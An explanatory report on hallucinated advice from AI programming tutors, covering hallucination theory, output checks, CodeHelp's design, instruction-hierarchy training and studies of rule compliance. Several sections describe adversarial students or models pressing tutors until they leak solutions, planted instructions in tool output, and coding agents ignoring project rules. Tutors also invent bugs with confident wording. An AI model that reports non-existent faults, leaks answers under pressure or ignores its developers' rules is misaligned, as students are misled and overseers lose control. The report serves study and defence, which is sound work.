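# Grounding and system-prompt constraints against hallucinated advice in AI programming tutors and coding assistants

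## What goes wrong when a language model advises a beginner programmer

AI programming tutors and coding assistants answer questions about code using a large language model, which is trained on huge collections of prose and source code. A student can paste in a function that misbehaves and get an explanation, a hint or a corrected version within seconds. Much of this advice is right, but some of it is hallucinated, meaning that it presents a false statement about the student's code, a library or a program's behaviour as fact. An experienced programmer will often catch such a statement, but a beginner is less likely to, because catching it takes much the same knowledge that the beginner is still learning.

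Developers have tried to prevent hallucinated advice by writing rules for the model and testing its replies before students see them. They have also used grounding, which means giving the model evidence, such as the student's code or the course notes, and requiring it to base its answer on that evidence. How well any of these methods can work depends on how the model produces a reply and what is false in it.

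### How a reply comes about

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives each message a role that identifies its source: the application's developer, the user, the model, or a tool such as a program that runs code. Software converts the list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. This process does not run the student's program or look up functions in the Python documentation. A developer can attach tools that do, and their results are added to the conversation as text. Without tools, the reply depends only on the prompt and the numerical parameters fixed in training.

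A tutor's developer writes the system prompt in advance. This text comes at the start of the conversation and tells the model how to behave, and the student usually does not see it. It can be as short as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python," an example from *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. An older Anthropic guide, *System prompts*, lists rules, reference material and standards for checking the output among the things a system prompt can contain. OpenAI calls the text that a tutor's developer writes a "developer message" and keeps "system message" for its own additions. It ranks a developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict, so a student who types "just give me the answer" should not get past a rule against giving answers.

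Training aims to make the model follow that ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it. The system prompt reaches the model as more tokens in the same input. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Anthropic says only that rule-breaking is "less likely" with a system prompt.

### Why fluent text can be false

A fluent reply is poor evidence that the advice is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that separates recurring patterns from one-off details. A model that learns to predict text learns grammar and spelling well because they recur everywhere. But a detail such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it can only produce an answer in the right format.

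Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a collection of plausible texts, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by the model's own probabilities: a text counts as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that this procedure puts on the wrong side (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The share of errors in what the model writes then obeys

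err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their true frequency in the language it learned from. A birthday has hundreds of wrong answers and one right one, and ordinary training keeps δ small, so the last two terms are close to zero. The remaining term sets a minimum error rate, so a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones. In a simplified setting, this minimum is roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even though the training text in the proof contains no errors.

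The theorem covers only the first stage of training. Later stages reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

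The argument carries over to programming fairly directly. Python's `statistics` module contains `mean`, `harmonic_mean` and `geometric_mean`. The naming pattern is easy to learn, and `statistics.positive_mean` fits it perfectly. Whether such a function exists is an arbitrary fact about the module. (It does not.)

A model can also give bad advice when the prompt contains the information it needs. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question. A tutor that misreads a loop in the student's code makes an intrinsic error. Good advice about code requires including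 the code in the prompt, but the model can still misread it.

### One faulty function and four kinds of bad advice

Suppose an exercise asks for the average of the positive numbers in a list that contains at least one positive number. A student hands in this Python function:

```python
def average_positive(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 0:
            total += n
    return total / len(nums)
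```

The loop adds up the right numbers, but the last line divides by the length of the whole list instead of the count of positive numbers. For `[2, 4, -6]`, the function returns 2 instead of the correct average, 3. For `[2, 4]`, it correctly returns 3, so a student who tests only lists of positive numbers will never see the bug.

A useful reply would point to the divisor. The replies below do not, and each goes wrong in its own way.

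| Kind of advice | Example reply | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent issue | "Your loop skips the last element." | The student's code, and a run on a list whose last number matters |
| Invented function or package | "Use `statistics.positive_mean(nums)`." | The standard library; for installable packages, the package registry |
| Wrong prediction of what code does | "`average_positive([2, 4])` returns 4." | The result of running that call |
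| Reliance on untaught material | "Use a list comprehension with `statistics.mean`." | A list of what the course has covered so far |

Non-existent issues are harder to refute by testing than they look, because a program can fail a test for a different reason from the one the tutor gave. Anyone who knows Python can see that `for n in nums` visits every element, so the complaint that the loop skips an element is false. Testing the complaint automatically requires a carefully chosen input. On `[-1, 5]`, the student's function returns 2.5. If the loop had skipped the 5, the total and the result would both have been 0, so this output refutes the complaint. But the correct answer to the exercise is 5, so a check that looked only at whether the function fails a test would find a failure and seem to confirm a fault in the loop.

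Invented names can be checked against a list of real ones. The standard library, meaning the modules that come with the language, is finite, and a program can query the public index of a package registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, give the example of `np.linear_regression`, a function that does not exist in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Sometimes the function is real but a parameter is invented. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, asked six models to write functions for real Python projects, and one produced `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`. The function `timedelta` exists and takes days or weeks, but it has no `year` parameter, so a check has to cover parameters as well as function names. Another model called `generate_default_schema()`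 in a project whose actual function had a longer name. Detecting that error required checking the project's own files, because neither the standard library nor a registry would have helped.

False predictions about what code will do are easiest to disprove when they are specific. Running a call once is enough to disprove a false claim that it returns 4. Predictions like "this will be slow on large lists" or "this may fail on some inputs" are much harder to check automatically because they don't specify an exact input or result.

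Advice that uses untaught material fits the definition of hallucinated advice only loosely. `statistics.mean([n for n in nums if n > 0])` is correct Python and solves the exercise, but giving it to a student in, say, the third week falsely implies that the student can be expected to follow it. *PLAID* (2025), a study of tools for computing instructors, notes earlier findings that model-written code may contain structures unfamiliar to novices. A Python reference can't settle whether advice has this defect, because the answer varies by course and week, so somebody has to write down what the course has taught. The grading prompt in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) shows one way to use such a record. It tells the model to judge students only on concepts taught up to a numbered module, and to offer anything later as an optional suggestion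 without taking off points.

Researchers on code generation often use "hallucination" more broadly. In their survey, Gao and colleagues include code that does the wrong job, such as a bubble sort when the request was for a merge sort. They reserve the word for confident but unfounded output, as opposed to ordinary mistakes, but acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. The distinction matters little in practice for a tutor, because both mislead the student, and in either case the developer needs to know what evidence would expose the error.

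### Asking the model and checking its reply

One way for a developer to keep invented functions such as `statistics.positive_mean` away from students is to instruct the model in the system prompt to recommend only functions that exist in the standard library. The instruction changes the input and therefore the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so it may well make invented functions rarer, but it does not give the model a list of the functions that exist.

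The other way is an output check, which tests the reply before the student sees it. A short program can find every `module.function` expression in the reply and look it up in an installed copy of Python. `statistics.positive_mean` fails this test however the model words the recommendation. The program can then withhold the reply or request a new one. An output check that runs code and compares the result with the advice is called an execution check.

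An instruction can fail on any reply without any sign of it in the reply, whereas a developer can describe an output check's gaps in advance. The name lookup will pass "your loop skips the last element", true or false, because that sentence contains no name to look up. It will also pass an invented function if the reply describes it without naming it. And it can block good advice, such as a correct warning that `statistics.positive_mean` does not exist, because the warning contains the nonexistent name. Some developers use another language model as the checker, which covers far more kinds of statement, but that model's verdict can be wrong for all the reasons above.

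### Help requests in a Finnish programming course

Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) measured these problems for beginners' code in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*. They used help requests from an open online course at Aalto University in Finland that teaches introductory programming in Dart. In 2022, the course's 4,247 students sent 831 requests after their solutions failed the automatic tests. The researchers chose the fifteen exercises with the most requests and drew ten requests at random from each, 150 in all. The teacher responsible for the course found 275 real issues in the programs, between one and six in each.

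The prompt contained the exercise text, any substantial starter code and the student's program, followed by a question in the student's voice. In the question, the student was taking an introductory Dart course, had code that did not work as expected, and wanted suggestions. The prompt ended with the instruction "Do not include a model solution, the corrected code, or automated tests". This instruction was in the same text as the question, not in a separate system prompt. The researchers left out the real messages, in which the students said little more than that they were stuck.

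After a first comparison in which OpenAI's older Codex model did worse, the team concentrated on GPT-3.5 with English prompts. They rated each reply yes or no on seven points:

| Does the reply … | Yes, out of 150 replies |
|---|---|
| mention at least one actual issue? | 82% |
| mention all actual issues? | 55% |
| report any non-existent issue? | 48% |
| contain duplicate or superfluous content? | 0% |
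| contain code? | 99% |
| contain what amounts to a model solution? | 65% |
| contain automated tests? | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40% for the first three. Those figures come from the initial comparison, which covered 30 of the requests.)

Almost half the replies, 72 of them, pointed the student to an error that did not exist. One student had to print a list in reverse order and had started the loop at `list.length`, one position past the end. GPT-3.5 found this error and explained it correctly, but it also said that "you have an extra closing curly brace at the end of the code block" and told the student to remove it to avoid a syntax error. The braces matched, so removing one would have caused a syntax error. A Dart compiler could have shown immediately that the claim was false.

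On that exercise, GPT-3.5 identified every actual issue in all ten replies, but four of them also reported issues that did not exist, so it is hard to attribute the invented issues to a failure to find the real ones. GPT-3.5 did much worse on one of the simplest tasks in the set, which was to read two numbers and print their difference. Nine of the ten replies contained a non-existent issue, and only one identified every actual issue. The researchers saw no obvious pattern across the exercises, though with ten requests for each, only a strong pattern would be visible.

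The wording also did not help students tell good advice from bad. A large majority of the replies sounded confident, including those that were completely wrong, and fewer than ten used phrases like "the issue might be". In at least twenty replies, the explanation did not match the accompanying code. One recommended moving a return statement to the end of a function but supplied code that left it where it was.

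Seventeen replies suggested features that the course had not covered and was not going to cover, including error handling, Dart's null safety and specific library functions for lists. One student had written a few lines with a broken loop and no variable for the input. The reply was warm and ended with a full solution that included a remark on Dart's null assertion operator. The prompt had said the course was introductory, but Hellas and colleagues saw little sign that this affected the replies.

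The prohibition also worked badly, with code appearing in 99% of the replies. None contained automated tests, which the same sentence forbade, but the study did not try the prompt without the prohibition, so GPT-3.5 might have omitted them anyway. The researchers judged fewer than ten replies fit to show to students unedited, mostly because the others contained solutions. They pointed out that a parser could strip the code from a reply before passing it on, which would replace an instruction with an output check. They did not try this, and it would not have removed the claim about an imaginary curly brace, which was in prose.

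Several features of the study limit how far its 48% figure applies elsewhere. The most important is that the results describe GPT-3.5 as of March 2023; later sections give current figures. The programs were in Dart, which is less common in training data than Python or Java. One person did the qualitative coding, and the model saw each request once, with no chance for the student to reply. Every program in the sample also had at least one real fault, so the study could not measure false rejection, which is when a model judges a correct program to be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports false rejection of 3.7% to 5.9% of correct programs, depending on the prompt. The 2023 results are useful mainly as a baseline and for their method, which scores invented issues separately from missed ones. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that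 other researchers have since used the same 150 requests to test GPT-4 as a judge of feedback, with the avoidance of hallucinated issues as one of three criteria.

### True answers that a tutor should withhold

Two thirds of those replies included a model solution, which is a different failure from the imaginary brace. Solution leakage means giving a student a complete answer when the tutor was told to give only hints, even if the answer is correct. A reply that prints the corrected `average_positive` function leaks the solution, while one that falsely says "Your loop skips the last element" misleads the student without revealing the solution.

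Work on tutoring in other subjects also counts partial answers as leakage. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares how tutors treat different groups of students, counts leakage whenever the tutor states part of the answer or a key intermediate result that the student was expected to derive, such as "20 + 4" for 2 × 12. By that standard, "divide by the number of positive values" would probably be leakage too, although many teachers would call it a good hint. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026), leakage depends on what the student is permitted to see, so the same text can break the rules during an exercise but be acceptable once the student is entitled to a worked solution. Checking for leakage therefore requires knowing what the student may see at that moment, whereas checking for hallucination requires evidence about the code, the library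 or the program's behaviour, regardless of permission.

Hallucinated advice and revealed solutions are easy to confuse because tutor designers often restrict both in the same prompt. The rules in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) require the model to use only course content and forbid it to reveal full solutions or answer outside the curriculum. A tutor could follow the rule on solutions and still, in every hint, point out faults that aren't in the student's code.

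The two aims can also conflict. Hellas and colleagues tried including a reference solution, the instructor's own correct program, in the prompt to help the model find the fault in a student's attempt. The replies often explained that solution instead and were more likely to repeat it, so the researchers took it out.

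## Restricting answers through the system prompt

Like the researchers in the Finnish study, Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023) found that models sometimes ignored instructions not to write code. Their paper, *CodeHelp*, describes a web application that answers programming students' questions. They wanted its replies to explain what is wrong without giving the student a solution to copy. No single prompt could make the models of the time meet all their requirements consistently, so they divided the work among three prompts and used ordinary software to check the text between prompts.

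### How CodeHelp produces a reply

Students using CodeHelp fill in a form with separate fields for the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and the question. CodeHelp inserts these into two prompts and sends both to a model at the same time.

One prompt has the model check whether the student has given enough information. The model must write out its reasoning, which tends to make its verdict more accurate, and then either request the critical information that is missing or summarise the question and write "OK." If the model requests more information, the student sees the request with an attempted answer below it. The designers kept the attempted answer because the model could be wrong about what was missing, and a student might otherwise face one clarification request after another. Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using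 a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant*, analysed 2,591 queries from a twelve-week trial and found that students often provided minimal information.

The other prompt produces the main answer. It tells the model to explain the problem and the concepts behind it, and to return an error if the student's text is off-topic or phrased as a command. Three consecutive sentences then forbid code, beginning with "Do not write any example code blocks." CodeHelp adds a similar sentence to the end of the student's question. An instructor can supply an "avoid set" of keywords that the reply should not contain. For example, if students are supposed to add up a list with a loop, the instructor can put `sum` in the set.

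Liffiton and colleagues write that the models appeared "strongly biased" towards complete solutions even when instructed otherwise, and did not always avoid the listed keywords. CodeHelp therefore generates two versions of the main answer and keeps the one that scores better on avoiding code blocks and forbidden keywords. If that version still contains a code block, CodeHelp uses a third prompt to have a model rewrite the text without it. Deleting the block would be simpler and more certain, but the remaining text might refer to the missing code. The cheap model that wrote the answers could not rewrite them reliably, so CodeHelp used a more expensive one, which succeeded "in nearly all cases".

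Searching for code blocks is an output check, but removing them still depends on an instruction, this time to another model. One reply that Sheese and colleagues reproduce ends with the statement that `//` is used for integer division, although `//` appears nowhere earlier in the reply. The statement probably refers to code that the third prompt had removed.

In *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education*, Denny, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) kept the check for code when they ran CodeHelp on the stronger GPT-4 at the University of Auckland, where 813 students sent it 6,051 queries.

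### What the checks let through

None of CodeHelp's checks tests whether an answer is true. Liffiton and colleagues give an example of the tool helping without writing code, in which a student wants a `while` loop that prints a string backwards. The reply correctly counts 11 characters in "Hello World" but wrongly numbers their positions from 11 down to 0. Python numbers them from 0 to 10, so a student who starts at position 11 immediately gets an `IndexError`. The reply passes CodeHelp's checks because it contains no code block, though running the suggested steps once would have exposed the mistake.

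In another of their examples, a student has called `word.remove(character)`. The reply correctly explains that Python strings have no `remove` method, then gives the call that does work, `word.replace(character, '')`. Since the student's function has only one substantive line, this call is practically the whole solution. But the prompt permits snippets within a sentence, and the software doesn't detect this one because it checks only for separate code blocks.

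Liffiton and colleagues acknowledge that some of CodeHelp's replies contain false statements, and the tool displays a warning about this above every answer. In their experience, the errors usually concerned a detail, while the general direction was right. The string example fits that description fairly well, though a beginner may find an off-by-one error in the advice as hard to deal with as one in their own code. In Auckland, a large majority of students agreed that the replies to three set tasks contained nothing false, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because students on an introductory course are not well placed to notice errors.

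### Four common rules and what a model needs to follow them

CodeHelp's ban on code is one of several rules developers commonly write for tutors. The model needs different information to follow each rule, even though the rules are worded similarly.

| Rule | Typical wording | What the model needs | Does it have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss only the code shown | "Comment only on code in the student's message." | The student's code | Yes, though it can misread it |
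| Use only the standard library | "Recommend only standard library functions. Do not invent functions." | A list of the functions and parameters in the student's version of Python | Only as far as it learned them in training |
| Say when unsure | "If you are not certain, say so." | A good estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong | Uncertain |
| Give no full solution | "Give hints. Do not write code for the student." | The text of its own reply and, for solutions in words, the exercise | Yes for code, partly for words |

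The rule about the code shown is useful when a student pastes in only part of a program. If the function calls `load_numbers()` from another file, the model has no evidence of what that call returns and should not guess. But the model can follow this rule and still make false statements about the code the student supplied. For example, it could say "Your loop skips the last element" about the `average_positive` function, even though the loop does not.

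"Do not invent functions" is much harder to follow. To leave out `statistics.positive_mean`, the model would have to identify it as nonexistent, and a model that could do that would be less likely to suggest it in the first place. The other half of the rule can work better, because the model may already distinguish `statistics`, which belongs to the standard library, from NumPy, which does not, and need only an instruction about which to prefer.

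The right answer can also depend on the student's version of Python. `itertools.batched` exists in Python 3.12 but not in 3.11, so a rule that omits the version is incomplete even if the model recalls every function correctly. A developer can help by stating the version and listing the permitted functions in the prompt. The model can then use the list instead of relying on recall, and the list may be short for an introductory course.

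A rule to admit uncertainty helps only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Suppose 20% of a tutor's replies are wrong, and it expresses doubt in 60% of the wrong replies and 10% of the right ones. Then 60% of the replies that express doubt are wrong, compared with 10% of the rest, which helps the student decide which advice to check. A tutor that begins every reply with "I might be mistaken" also follows the rule, but its warning doesn't help the student tell good advice from bad. Counting how often a model hedges is therefore not enough to show that the rule works. Benchmarks that reward guessing are another reason to doubt that it does.

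The ban on code requires the least knowledge to follow. The model needs only the text of its reply to avoid starting a code block, not facts about Python or the student, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why GPT-3.5 ignored the ban. A ban on *solutions* is less clear-cut, since a hint without code can still complete a short exercise, while a hint of the same length might give away very little of a longer assignment. A ban on code is easy to state and check, but it lets through some solutions written in words.

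### How models learn to put the system prompt first

A clear rule is of little use if a student can cancel it by asking, so developers train models to give the system prompt priority. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI described a method in 2024 that used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies that follow the rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Because OpenAI gave little information about its data, Mu and colleagues built and published their own dataset.

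They collected 1,850 system prompts, mostly written by users of OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar service called HuggingChat. A model extracted the rules from each prompt and wrote about five user messages that fitted the rules and five that conflicted with them. For a tutor, "Why does my function return 2?" would fit and "Just give me the code" would conflict. GPT-4o then wrote replies to the resulting 18,497 messages, and these became the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

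The next stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same messages. GPT-4o's reply served as the good one. The bad one came from Mistral 7B, a smaller model that breaks system prompts more often, and another model picked the worst of its three attempts. Training then reduces the following quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )

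Here p is the probability the model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good reply's probability relative to the bad one's rises from its starting value. No term in the formula stands for a rule or its rank, so the model can learn about priority only from the pairs. If both replies in a pair keep to real functions, or both invent one, that pair does little to train the model to stop inventing functions.

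After both stages of training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all the benchmarks in the study, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its own method. Mu and colleagues also tested the model with tools whose output contained planted instructions. On the easiest tasks, the share of planted instructions it carried out fell from 4.2% to zero, and the share of users' own tasks it completed did not fall.

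Their main benchmark used 14 realistic system prompts kept out of the training data. It had 239 handwritten cases and 504 in which the conversation contained examples of unrelated tasks. GPT-4o marked each reply as a pass or a fail, and agreed with the researchers on 94% of the 134 replies they marked themselves. Adding a list of banned words made the handwritten cases considerably harder, which is a bad sign for features like CodeHelp's avoid set.

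Models failed more often as the number of rules grew, even when nobody tried to make them break the rules. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that". They ran 100 tests on each of five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The pass rates of all five approached zero as the number of rules neared 20. Part of this decline is expected because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all 5 rules 77% of the time and all 20 only 36% of the time. The real prompts in the collection contained 5.1 rules on average, so a tutor with a page of instructions has more rules to follow than most.

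When the researchers gave the models their own replies and told them to correct any departure from the system prompt, the results were mixed.

### Keeping the rules when the user pushes

Newer models handle direct conflicts between the system prompt and a user's request much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, while the open-weight Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%.

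The wording of the system prompt made a large difference to how often models kept a rule when directly asked to break it. Average compliance with the rule was 78.3% when the prompt stated it once and plainly, and 93.2% when the prompt also closed off workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version, which also dictated how to refuse, scored 85.0%. Replies to that version had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule, so the lower score does not mean that models broke the original rule more often. In a programming tutor, "Do not write code, even if the student asks for it" is likely to work better than "Do not write code."

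Most compliance studies, including this one, measure broken policies or leaked answers, not false advice about a student's code. McCauley and colleagues come closest, with a group of tests on whether models report information accurately and completely when the user asks them not to. Models met these requirements 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for restrictions on topic and attitude, and they retained specified details in only 68.7% of the relevant tests. The researchers stress that staying on a permitted topic does not make a statement accurate. But even in the accuracy tests, the model had the correct information and a user was pressing it to misreport it, so these tests would not detect a tutor that misreads a loop without any prompting.

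How well a system prompt restricts answers depends considerably on whether the user persists. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, generated 300 sets of rules for assistants in 30 industries and tested models on 1,100 individual prohibitions. They put the rules in the system prompt and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the replies broke them.

| Model | One forbidden request | Forbidden request after 2–4 permitted ones | Sustained adversarial pressure |
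|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

The low violation rates are good evidence that system prompts work in ordinary use. GPT-4o clearly did what the rules forbid in 9.6% of single requests without the rules and 0.2% with them. Slightly longer conversations did not increase violations, except with the smallest Llama model.

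The last column is not directly comparable with the others because the researchers counted a prohibition as broken if any of up to five different conversations succeeded. Another model planned these conversations and adapted to the replies as it went. If GPT-4o had failed each conversation with the same probability, independently of the others, 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per conversation, still far more than 0.2%. The judging was also less certain here. On a small sample of GPT-4o's conversations, agreement between GPT-4.1 and human annotators was 0.51, compared with 0.73 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

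CodeHelp's designers made each query independent and allowed no follow-up questions, because they expected replies to go wrong more often as a conversation grew. This helps keep the tutor within the system prompt's rules, but it also stops a confused student from asking what the tutor meant.

### How often tutors give the answer away

Students do test a tutor's limits, though most of their messages do not try to get around them. In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined logs from PeteChat, a tutor for an undergraduate Python course, from before it had rules against giving solutions. Of 142 student messages, 7.0% sought a direct answer and 13.4% probed what the system would do. During homework, the share of probing messages rose to 22.0%. PeteChat sometimes supplied complete solutions, which shows the need for rules. The designers then added restrictions but have not reported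 results from the restricted version.

Instructions alone often fail when a student pushes hard for the answer. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutors the correct solution, told them not to reveal it, and trained another model to play a student who wanted it. On programming tasks, the tutor gave the answer away in 88% of conversations.

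Zhao and colleagues tried two defences. One told the tutor to plan how it would guide the student before writing each reply. On programming tasks, this cut leakage from 88% to 41%, and on multiple-choice questions from 88% to 10%. The other was an output check, in which a second model looked for the answer in each draft and a third rewrote the draft if it found one. The fullest comparison comes from 240 mathematics problems:

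| Tutor model | Instruction alone | With planning | With output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |

Planning is only an instruction, but it did at least as well as the output check on all three models. An instruction can evidently work well when the model has everything it needs to follow it, and here the tutor had the exact answer it was supposed to withhold. The check with a second model did poorly for Qwen2.5 7B. Zhao and colleagues note that its success depends on how well the models can recognise and rewrite a reply that gives too much away.

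These rates describe an extreme case. When the simulated student was an ordinary model told to be uncooperative, the same three tutors leaked answers in only 4% to 14% of conversations, partly because the student often solved the problem itself. The tutors were also small models by current standards. GPT-5 was far better at withholding answers, although some of its hints were too transparent.

A check that is given the correct answer can be much simpler than a second model. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tested two small tutors, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 60 four-step mathematics problems. The system prompt told them not to give away final answers to homework, but under one kind of pressure they gave them away in 67% and 75% of attempts. Adding a check that withheld any reply containing the final answer reduced leakage to zero for both.

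The zero holds only for that kind of pressure. Another kind obtained the solution in 58% of attempts from one tutor and 100% from the other, and the simple check made no difference because the replies never stated the final answer. To deal with this, Muttineni and colleagues built a check that works out what a student could deduce from everything the tutor has revealed so far. It divides the solution into steps and keeps a record for each student across separate conversations. If D is the set of results already revealed and M is the set of methods already demonstrated, the steps within the student's reach form the smallest set C for which

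C = D ∪ { steps whose method is in M and whose inputs are all in C }

The check withholds a reply that would bring the final answer into C or leave more than half of the student's unsolved steps within reach. With this check, leakage fell from 58% to 8% and from 100% to 18%, and simulated students who were trying to learn still completed 98% of the problems. In a separate simulation, reducing the permitted share from a half to a quarter lowered the completion rate of weaker students from 94.0% to 85.9%.

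Applying the method to programming would take more work. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a number that software can search for. But there are many correct ways to write `average_positive`, and a search for the instructor's version would miss most of them. Muttineni and colleagues say that code would need its own way of dividing a solution into steps. CodeHelp avoids the problem by treating every code block as a possible solution, so it also removes harmless examples.

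A developer can also screen what students ask. In CodeHelp, the model that answers also does the screening, because the main prompt instructs it to return an error for off-topic questions. *CodeGuard* (Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues, 2026) found that general models screened requests poorly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were given definitions and one example of each category, then had to label requests as irrelevant to a computing course, acceptable, or unacceptable, such as those seeking a full answer to graded work. They scored 0.62 and 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.33. A small model trained for the task scored 0.93.

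That 0.93 may be optimistic for a real course. The irrelevant and acceptable requests came from different existing collections, and language models wrote the unacceptable ones, so the trained filter could have learned to recognise the style of each source. Even a perfect filter would not stop the tutor from giving a false answer to a legitimate question.

### Project instruction files in coding assistants

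Professional programmers give their assistants standing rules in a similar way. A coding agent is an assistant that can edit files and run commands by itself. Many projects contain a text file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that tells agents how to work there. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent adds the file's contents to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps them there throughout. The file therefore works like a system prompt written by the project's own developers.

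Researchers disagree about whether the files help, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 software projects. In one test, model-written files slightly reduced agents' success at fixing reported problems, while developer-written files slightly increased it.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents follow individual instructions in real projects. The researchers used a language model to extract 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of these files and to write short programs to check them against the changes agents had made. They could not check many of the instructions afterwards. "Run the linter", for instance, tells the agent to run a tool that looks for style problems, but the finished code does not show whether the agent did. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions.

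On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. This split is partly due to small samples, since a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change and could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents followed 86% either always or never. A developer who sees agents follow three rules therefore still knows little about whether they will follow a fourth.

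The 59.8% figure is rough. Only 71.3% of the 94 checking programs the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. Some were too strict, often because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, and others counted an instruction as followed when it did not apply. The study also cannot show how many of the instructions agents would have followed without the file.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with a single rule. They added a line to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, requiring the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran every combination three times. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

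| Model | "Add the comment …" | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify a function …" | "Never add or modify a function without …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The task requires no knowledge that the model might lack, and no user argues against the rule. Even so, with the best wording, Claude Opus 5 left out at least one comment in more than a fifth of sessions. The two open-weight models almost always left out at least one, but they ran in different agent software from the Claude models, which may have caused some of the omissions.

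Conditional wording did worse than a direct instruction for every model, though the differences for Qwen3-Coder-Next were too small to mean much. "Never" had a striking effect on Claude Sonnet 5, and tutors' rules contain many prohibitions. But the researchers tried only one sentence of each kind, and the prohibition they tested was a roundabout way of requiring the agent to add something. A rule such as "Never write code for the student" requires it to leave something out, which may be easier.

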